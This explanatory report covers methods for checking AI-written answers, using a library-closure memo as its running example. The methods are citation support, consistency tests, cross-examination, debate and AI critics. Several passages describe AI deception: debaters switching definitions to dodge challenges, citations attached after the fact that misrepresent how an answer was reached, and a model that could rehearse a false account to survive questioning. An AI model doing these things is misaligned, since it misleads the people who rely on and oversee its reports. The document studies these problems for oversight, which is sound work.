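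| A neighbouring town closed a branch, and lending at its main library did not fall. | A newspaper article that reports the closure but not the lending | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| So few readers would be lost. | None | 0 | None cited |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The newspaper article gets no credit, even though it supports half of the statement that cites it. Partial support is a known weakness of the method. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts matched human ones 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision.

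Other systems use the same names for looser tests. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, counts a citation as precise if the passage supports some key points of the statement. The newspaper article would pass, raising precision to 80%. When a statement has no citation, DEEPRUBRIC's judge first decides whether it needs one. Summaries of claims that already have citations don't. If the judge treats "So few readers would be lost" as such a summary, recall for the same memo rises to 2/3, or 67%, because the score no longer counts the inference that the recommendation depends on.

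Gao and colleagues also showed that a system can score almost perfectly on either measure by copying out the first passage it finds and citing it. They guard against this by also scoring the text's fluency and whether it contains the expected answers. A soft answer has no list of expected answers, so a memo that merely repeated the annual report would score very well on citations but be useless to the council.

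### How well current research agents do

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program then extracted every cited sentence and fetched the page, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are six of the 14:

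| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's citations link to working pages about the right subject, but according to the judge, fewer than half support the claims they are cited for.

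The exact percentages deserve some caution. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it, some of which the author may not have meant it to cover. The judge also failed any sentence whose support was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it. A more lenient test would give higher scores, but only a much more lenient one would close the 46-point gap between relevance and support.

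Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its tools, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's score for supported facts fell from 78.6% at two calls to 45.9% at ten and 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

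The finding is based on two models, and the results for each depth don't include the number of citations checked. Longer reports may also contain more sentences per citation, which would lower the score under the program's rule even if the model read its sources just as carefully. Still, that alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 79% to 17%. A council that receives two memos should not assume that the one based on more searches has better citations.

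### Where the errors enter

Many research agents are made up of several agents. In a common arrangement, a searcher summarises pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced bad citations through this chain in three open-source systems, using 20 research questions. Cited sources fully supported 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

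The trace begins with a sentence in the final report that fails the support test. A judge model compares the sentence with the material that the orchestrator received and looks for four kinds of error:

- Nothing the orchestrator received fully supports the sentence.
- The support exists, but it came without a citation.
- The support had a citation, and the orchestrator dropped it.
- The orchestrator kept some of the citations it needed and lost others.

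If the judge finds none of these, it moves back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the test there. Four annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge's verdict matched their final label on 76% of them.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the trace runs backwards and stops at the first error it meets, so when both agents got a sentence wrong, the error is attributed to the orchestrator.

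The kind of error matters more to a reader than its origin. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims that nothing in the agent's input fully supported. Most of the others were lost or incomplete citations, where the claim may be true and the right source may be somewhere in the system's files. In MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit's errors were worse because 95% of them were unsupported claims, often precise statistics attached to sources that did not contain them. An ordinary citation check scores all of these errors 0.

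Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the improvement is promising but not certain. Tracing errors this way requires a full log of what each agent read and wrote, which a system's developer has but a council reading the finished memo usually lacks.

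### Whether the source is reliable

None of these tests of support checks whether the source itself is correct. A post on Reddit, a discussion site, can support a statement word for word and still be wrong. In the study by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models.

A program can look up whether a paper has been retracted, or flag a page because of its age or publisher. The remaining questions need a reader who knows something about the subject. The citation will pass every automatic test even if a consultant hired to cut costs wrote the report on the neighbouring town, or if that town counted renewals as loans.

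### Citations attached after the fact

A model can cite a real, reliable source that fully supports a sentence, even though it wrote the sentence without using that source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes the sentence from memory and then finds a document that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization.

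Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program attached the closest matching passage to each statement. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% when ChatGPT was given passages before answering. But their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. A better search would find more supporting passages, but the citations still wouldn't show where the answer came from.

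Giving the model its sources before it writes makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The model answered a question from five passages. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

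The citation moved in this way for about 14% of statements on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three research agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57% with a larger model, but without a comparison run. Khan and Bhuyan show why a comparison is needed. When they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, the new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, so the high rates can't be attributed to them.

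The result can be read more charitably, because the instructions told the model to answer from the passages, and after the change the cartoon summary did contain some of the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. On the other hand, the test catches only models that match words carelessly, so a model that wrote from memory and then chose its sources with care would pass.

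For a plain fact, it matters little whether the author read the source before or after writing the claim. If the budget lists the branch's cost as 240,000 a year, that figure is supported either way. The order matters more when a reader treats the citations as a record of the author's reasoning. Suppose the model behind the library memo was biased towards closure from the start, and then searched for a town where closing a branch had gone well. The citation to the neighbouring town is accurate, but the council may take it to mean that the model looked at what had happened elsewhere and found this result. The search would have passed over any towns where lending collapsed, and checking the memo's citations won't reveal them. The council might also expect the advice to change if the source were refuted, when the model might simply look for another town.

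Someone who can rerun the author can test this more directly by replacing the report on the neighbouring town with one in which lending fell sharply, then asking for the memo again. If the new memo recommends closure just as confidently, the original report probably had little influence on the recommendation.

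## Testing an answer for inconsistency by questioning its author

Rerunning the model that wrote an answer can also reveal errors when there is no source to replace. Consistency tests do this by repeating the question, asking a follow-up or asking about something closely related. They need no answer key, so they can check parts of an answer that rest on judgment and that no document can confirm.

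### Relations that right answers must satisfy

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows whether either figure is right, but a team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one figure must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this reasoning into a general test for models whose answers people cannot check directly. Software engineers have long tested programs in a similar way.

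The test starts with a relation between questions that a person can verify. Here, the first event cannot happen without the second. The right answers must then also be related, even though nobody knows them, so the first probability cannot exceed the second. A model is consistent if its answers satisfy this second relation whenever the questions satisfy the first. One violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, although it doesn't show which, while passing the test proves much less.

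Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it doesn't affect the game. Leela's score still changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. A search designed to find large failures found up to nine times more than random sampling, so a short list of random tests can make a model look more consistent than it is.

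OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When asked how likely one event is if another happens, GPT-4 badly violated the rules of probability in 58.8% of cases.

Another of their tests uses a question that depends more on judgment. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again for versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record and everything else unchanged. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The test finds clearly inconsistent pairs of decisions, though it can't establish who deserves bail.

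A checker could do the same with the library memo, which gives falling visits as a reason to close the branch. The checker would ask the author about a second branch that matches the first except that its visits fell by 40% instead of 18%. If the author recommends keeping the second branch open, at least one of the two recommendations is wrong by the memo's own reasoning.

### Repeating the question

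Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use this variation to find invented facts. A fact that the model learned well should recur in most answers, while an invented detail should change from one answer to the next. The most accurate version of their method has four steps:

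1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Put the original question to the author again, 20 times in their main experiment.
3. Ask a judge model, for each sentence and each new answer, whether the new answer supports the sentence.
4. Score each sentence by the share of new answers that don't support it.

A sentence that 18 of the 20 new answers fail to support gets a score of 0.9, which marks it as probably false.

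The researchers tested the method on 238 short articles, mostly biographies, that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators found that 73% of the sentences were at least partly false. When the researchers ranked sentences by their scores, the area under the precision-recall curve (which reaches 100 if every false sentence ranks above every true one) was 93.4, against 73.0 for a random ranking. On the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in articles that also contained some truth, the method scored 53.2, against 29.7 for a random ranking. That score rose to 65.3 when the judge read the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the author's new answers, so a source, where one exists, is better evidence than consistency among the author's answers.

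The method takes a lot of computation, but Manakul and colleagues found that it worked almost as well with four new answers as with 20. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts, which made errors easier to correct than when the check identified only whole sentences.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the new answers with one another. They collect ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple form of the calculation, where *p* is the share of answers in a group:

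semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of *p* × log *p*)

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven mean one thing and three another, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. High entropy is a sign that the answer depends on chance.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the measure gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79% of the time on average. Entropy calculated from the exact wording did so 69% of the time. The models were open ones such as LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old.

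Repeating the question works less well for long answers, because one biography may describe a person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a long answer into claims and, for each claim, have a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then ask the answer's author these questions and compare the replies.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims in another way. It draws 25 new answers, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across those three groups. The entropy is 0 whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so anyone who uses this version should look at the groups as well as the score. SelfCheckGPT would give its worst possible score to a claim that all 25 answers contradict.

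Disagreement between answers means something slightly different when the answer is a recommendation. Suppose that in ten runs the author recommends closing the library branch seven times and keeping it open three times. If the question is close, this split may fairly reflect the arguments, and it doesn't show that closing the branch is wrong. But the council would want to know that the advice depends partly on chance, and it can't learn this from one confident memo.

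### Cross-examination

Repeating a question tests only the answer to that question, but a second model can ask what else would have to be true if the answer were correct. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model receives a claim and writes questions for its author. It reads the replies, asks follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, the author had claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the author named Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

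The examiner and the author can be the same model with different instructions. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76% to 84% of wrong claims across four sets of factual questions, and 82% to 87% of its rejections were correct. Asking the author whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the wrong claims.

ChatGPT was wrong least often on the LAMA question set, where about 19% of its claims were false. Per 1,000 of these claims, the examination would reject roughly 145 of the 191 false ones and 22 of the 809 true ones. This is a good result, but the questions have short answers that a reader could check in most reference books.

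In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) question the explanation an author gives for an answer, which is closer to what checking a soft answer requires. Their program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements and looks for links between them. It turns a link into a yes/no question and records the reply that would be consistent with what the author has already written. In one case, a guest at a charity dinner donated items for auction while another handed out flyers, and the question was who was giving. The author chose the guest with the flyers, so the program asked whether donating items is giving. A "yes" would contradict the author's choice.

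Some of the program's questions are about whether one fact implies another. For the library memo, one might be "Does steady lending in the neighbouring town imply that few readers would be lost here?" This question reconnects statements 3 and 4, which claim splitting had separated.

Human raters gave full marks to 45% of the best version's attempts, while 30% produced no usable question. When a language model wrote the questions without the program, 38% got full marks, and another 45% were proper yes/no questions that could not have revealed a contradiction. These results come from only 20 explanations, all written by one model. Villa and colleagues did not measure how many wrong explanations the questions would expose.

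An author that can see where follow-up questions are leading can evade them by choosing whichever meaning of a word suits the latest challenge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe encountering this problem at OpenAI in late 2019, in experiments where two people argued for opposite answers before a judge. In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and supports this by counting two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the count of two is right, but the argument has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7. The debater can switch definitions to defend whichever step is challenged.

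The proposed remedy is to ask a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim. The copy has access to the argument but not the challenge that followed, so it can't adjust the definition to avoid that challenge. The opponent may ask several times and show the judge one of the replies. If the copies all give the same definition, the opponent attacks the step that this definition makes false. If they disagree, the judge sees the contradiction.

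People cannot copy themselves, so the researchers had to devise substitutes, such as replaying the argument from an earlier point. With a language model, a checker can restart the saved conversation from that point. For the library memo, it is worth asking a copy that has seen only the memo to choose what "readers" means in "so few readers would be lost". If it means borrowers, the lending figures are relevant, but the statement leaves out people who come to read the newspapers. If it means everyone who uses the branch, the lending figures don't support the statement.

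Barnes and colleagues thought the device helped in several examples but did not report how often. They also worried that a debater might give replies too vague to contradict anything.

### Probabilities that someone could bet against

Forecasts allow stricter tests, because the rules of probability specify how they must fit together. Suppose the author of the library memo gives these forecasts for the year after the branch closes:

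- The main library opens later in the evening (A): 50%.
- The main library's visits rise (B): 40%.
- Both happen: 10%.
- At least one happens: 60%.

These four probabilities are inconsistent, although they pass simpler checks. The chance of both events is lower than the chance of either one, and the chance of at least one lies between 50% and 90%, as it must. But P(A) + P(B) must also equal P(A and B) + P(A or B), because each side counts 2 when both events happen and 1 when only one does. Here the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7.

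Betting shows what is wrong with this. Treat each forecast as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and suppose the author will buy or sell at those prices. A bettor sells the author tickets on A and on B for 0.9 in total, and buys tickets on "both" and on "at least one" for 0.7. This leaves 0.2 in hand, and the tickets then cancel out:

| What happens | Bettor pays on A and B | Bettor collects on "both" and "at least one" | Profit |
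|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only A or only B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The bettor needs to know nothing about libraries. Whatever happens, the author loses 0.2.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure inconsistency with ten rules of probability. They started with a forecasting question, had a model write logically related ones, and used another model call to confirm that the relation held. They then put each question to the forecaster separately and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers.

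In their version the price moves as the bettor trades, which makes an error near 0% or 100% count for more than the same error near 50%. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 × log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score nearly 0.06. The four library forecasts score about 0.025 under the same kind of market, so they fail.

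Now suppose that the author gives 90% for A, 90% for B, 85% for both and 95% for at least one. The two sums are equal, and no bettor can guarantee a profit. Suppose also that the author gives these same forecasts for a hundred towns, and A happens in only ten. Forecasting error is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The author's forecasts are consistent, but their Brier score for A is 0.73, much worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

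### How well inconsistency predicts error

A test that misses some bad forecasts can still be useful if inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with accuracy for a range of models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions whose answers had since become known. The table gives the correlation between the betting measure and the Brier score for five of the ten rules and for all ten together. A value near 1 means the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

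| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

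How well inconsistency predicts a forecaster's accuracy depends heavily on which rule is tested. Breaking the rule in the worked example guarantees a loss, but it is almost no guide to accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters who did worse on the most obvious test, asking for the probability of the opposite, tended to be more accurate. The rule about conditional probabilities was the best predictor of accuracy on one set of questions and a good one on the other.

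Better models tend to be more accurate and more consistent, which accounts for part of these correlations. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The ten rules combined gave only slightly higher correlations. These correlations also compare whole forecasters, so the council can't use them to tell whether the 70% in its memo is one of the bad forecasts.

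Paleka and colleagues cite an even weaker result from a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between a model's accuracy and how consistently it answers reworded questions. That study used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, on which a model can easily give the same wrong answer every time.

If inconsistency caused the errors, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its forecasts to make them consistent with each other. The same adjustment would change the four library forecasts to roughly 44%, 34%, 12% and 66%. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts became more consistent on the rules used in the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules. This makes sense, because the adjustment uses only the forecaster's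 own numbers and no new information about the world.

Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its rate of large failures on such pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

These figures describe models from 2022 to 2024 and may not hold for current ones. GPT-4 contradicted itself less than GPT-3.5-turbo on every rule that Fluri and colleagues tested, so newer models may do better still. But progress has not been steady, since o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that failed the consistency threshold in more than half of the pairs. Even if contradictions are now rarer, the consistent answers are not necessarily right more often.

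### False alarms

Many apparent contradictions arise because the questions differ in meaning. Fluri and colleagues checked by hand that their reworded questions meant the same as the originals, but they acknowledge that some pairs may still have described different events. This mistake is easy to make with answers that rest on judgment. "Will the main library absorb the visits?" could mean that its own visits rise by as much as the branch loses, or that the people who used the branch start going there. Those events can have different probabilities, so an author that gives 70% for one and 50% for the other may be right both times.

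Harmless differences in detail can also cause false alarms. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, one question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program grouped them separately because the year does not imply the exact day, so it flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Small differences between runs are also normal. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model that gives a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in the next is not broken, so they use a threshold. Larger differences are harder to attribute to chance. Fluri and colleagues repeated exactly the same question four times and found that chance accounted for less than a fifth of the large failures they had seen with reworded questions.

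Even when a contradiction is real, the original claim may be correct and the reply to a follow-up question wrong. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found wrong replies of this kind in about 45% of the cases where the examiner had rejected a correct claim. Their method also rejects a claim whenever the examiner reaches no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations. A checker who finds a contradiction in the memo should therefore find out which statement is wrong before removing either.

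Some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. If the council reads that the main library will probably not absorb the visits, it may hire more staff there, and the library may then absorb them. The author can therefore reasonably give different probabilities before and after the council reads the memo. Fluri and colleagues say that their tests don't handle this case.

### False passes

These methods mainly miss errors where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) put each question to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, ten times. For about 12% of its false answers, all ten replies were identical, so their semantic entropy was 0. The paper proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model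 is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

Rewording the question catches some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from those that recur under any wording. (It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary at random.) An author that repeats the same mistake ten times may correct it when the wording changes slightly, which suggests that it could have given the right answer. Asking a question in ten equivalent wordings is therefore a better test than asking it ten times in the same words.

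Cross-examination can fail to expose a false claim if the author's other mistakes are consistent with it. In one examination, the author had claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. When the examiner asked about the number of corners, the author repeated eight and added that three edges meet at each. Both answers are true of a cube, so they didn't contradict each other. Cohen and colleagues found wrong replies to follow-up questions in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim. An author that searches the web can also be consistently wrong if it finds the same mistaken page every time.

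An author can also stay consistent by repeating earlier replies that it can still see. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the author's instructions include the previous rounds of the examination. Putting each question to a fresh copy of the model prevents this, although the copies still share any errors the model learned in training.

Cohen and colleagues tested deliberate falsehoods by asking ChatGPT to make up false answers and then questioning it about them. With a majority vote, the examiner rejected between 87% and 99% of these answers, a higher share than for ChatGPT's honest mistakes. But some of the answers were implausible, such as one that placed a town called Fontenay in Antarctica, and nothing in the experiment rewarded ChatGPT for defending them. A model with an incentive to deceive could prepare a false account in advance and keep to it. Barnes and colleagues expected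 dishonest debaters to try this, and relied on an opponent who could find the flaw in the account once it had stopped changing.

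## Asking a second model to find faults

A second model can critique the advice itself, including weak inferences and missing considerations that the other methods tend not to check. An answer can cite its sources correctly and stay consistent under questioning but still give bad advice.

It is hard to judge whether a memo is good because the judge has to weigh everything in it at once. Models do this badly when they grade whole research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that dense tables and figures often swayed them, and that they overlooked whether the data were correct. A critique gives the judge narrower questions. If the critic writes that the memo never gives the cost of longer evening hours, the judge can check whether the cost is there and, if it isn't, consider whether the recommendation depends on it.

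In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists three such questions about criticisms of research papers. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they decided whether it was significant, and if it was at least somewhat significant, whether the critic had given enough evidence for it. This order saves work because nobody has to discuss the seriousness of a fault that doesn't exist.

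The narrower questions are not always easier. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may raise complex economic questions, which may require predictions about the effects of climate change. With the library memo, a judge can usually find out whether a fault is real by reading a document or asking somebody in the town. Deciding whether the fault is serious may still take judgment, but only about one point instead of the whole memo.

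### Writing and checking a critique

The critic needs the original question, the answer and the material the answer is based on. Saunders and colleagues gave their critic the passage that the answer summarised, and Kim and colleagues gave theirs each paper's figures, supplementary files and code, where these existed. A critic given only the library memo can find a weak inference but can't check whether the memo quotes the budget correctly.

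Each comment should start with a quotation. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critic copies a passage from the answer and then explains what is wrong with it. A program can confirm that the passage appears in the answer, and the judge knows where to look. Kim and colleagues also had their critics quote evidence from the paper, its code or an outside source. A critic can't quote a missing fact, so it has to quote the conclusion that the fact would change.

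A critique of the library memo might contain these four comments:

| Passage quoted | Alleged fault | Is it real? | Is it serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Visits to the branch fell 18% in five years" | The memo gives no source. | No, it cites the annual reports. | |
| "The branch costs 240,000 a year" | The memo doesn't name the currency. | Yes | No, the council knows its own currency. |
| "The saving would pay for longer evening hours" | The memo never gives the cost of longer hours. | Yes | Yes, one of the main benefits depends on it. |
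| "Close the branch" | The branch may be the only place in the area with free internet access. | The judge has to ask the town. | Yes, if it is true. |

A model told to find faults will report some in any answer. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so getting a critique did not mean the answer had a fault. Counting comments is therefore a poor way to grade an answer, and someone has to check whether the comments are right.

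The checker also has to decide how many critiques to generate. Saunders and colleagues generated eight, varied the randomness of the wording, removed duplicates and put the most promising ones first. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 and used a scoring model to pick one. But more drafts from the same model may add little. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. Running a model three times uncovered no errors that a single run had missed. The best single model caught 71 errors, while all the general-purpose models together caught 91. Using two or three different critics is probably better than generating many drafts from one.

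The judge then checks each comment independently by opening the source, redoing the sum or asking someone who knows the branch. A complaint can be wrong even if the critic repeats it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), two models invented or distorted errors when they looked for contradictions in research papers, and repeated them when they looked for errors in the statistics and results.

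### Planted flaws in summaries

The first large test of written critiques used the simple task of summarising one aspect of a passage. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to write these summaries and to criticise them. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting, since the king was a character from Minecraft.

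The researchers asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, and half saw eight critiques from the model, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was. This experiment produced the 50% gain that Leike reported. The figure alone is weak evidence, because people may simply have accepted bad criticisms. Most of the additional faults were minor, and many were omissions from the summary.

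A harder test used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers recorded the flaw, then checked whether other people's criticisms identified it. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people who saw the model's critiques found it 45% of the time, each figure give or take about five points. The writers judged 73% of the criticisms valid when people worked alone and 71% when they had the model's help. The critiques therefore helped people find more real faults without noticeably increasing the share of invalid criticisms. But even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took at most about ten minutes.

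### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to point to the fault. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap between detection and critique by choosing between two answers to the same question in two ways:

1. The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the better one.
2. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether the critique is valid and how severe the fault is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe fault.

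If choosing answers by the model's estimates gives better results than choosing by its critiques, the estimates contain information that the critiques don't convey. This was the case for summaries, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Among four artificial tasks, choosing by estimates also gave better answers for a logic puzzle, but choosing by critiques gave better answers for addition and reading comprehension.

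The gap does not prove that the model detects particular faults without reporting them. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might instead identify a summary's writer from the style and judge the summary by that writer's usual poor quality. The models are also more than four years old, and newer ones may be better at explaining their judgments. Still, it takes little effort to ask a critic for an overall estimate as well as a list of faults. If the critic rates the memo as probably flawed but lists only trivial faults, the council has a reason to look harder, though it won't know where.

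### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers then trained a critic, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques of these programs.

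CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, even though they typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. An ordinary version of ChatGPT also caught more than they did. The researchers don't rule out that people could do better. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the software libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

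The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial points than people did. These errors are hard to separate from the successes, because a longer list is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a formula for choosing among candidate critiques:

score = estimated quality + bonus × number of comments

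A larger bonus favours longer lists, which miss less and invent more. The researchers did not know which setting would help human judges most.

Suppose a short list of comments has four entries, three of which identify real faults, and a long list has twelve, five of which do. The long list has two more real faults, but the judge must check eight more comments. If each check takes ten minutes, the judge spends an extra 80 minutes to find those two faults. That is worthwhile for a memo that closes a public building, but not for someone sorting through thousands of answers.

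Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second raters gave an equally low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading the critique may also have led some raters to give a lower score. But the result suggests that a critic trained mainly on code can find faults in other kinds of answers.

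Critics no longer need special training to be useful. The experiments from 2026 mostly use general-purpose models with suitable instructions. McAleese and colleagues warned that they had tested only short programs and that their critics could not look through several files. The critics in Kim and colleagues' study could open a paper's files, and one supported its complaint about a program by running a small version of the code and making it fail.

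### When a critic improves the verdict

A critic can be good at finding faults and still not help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic does help, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. A strong model wrote an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right.

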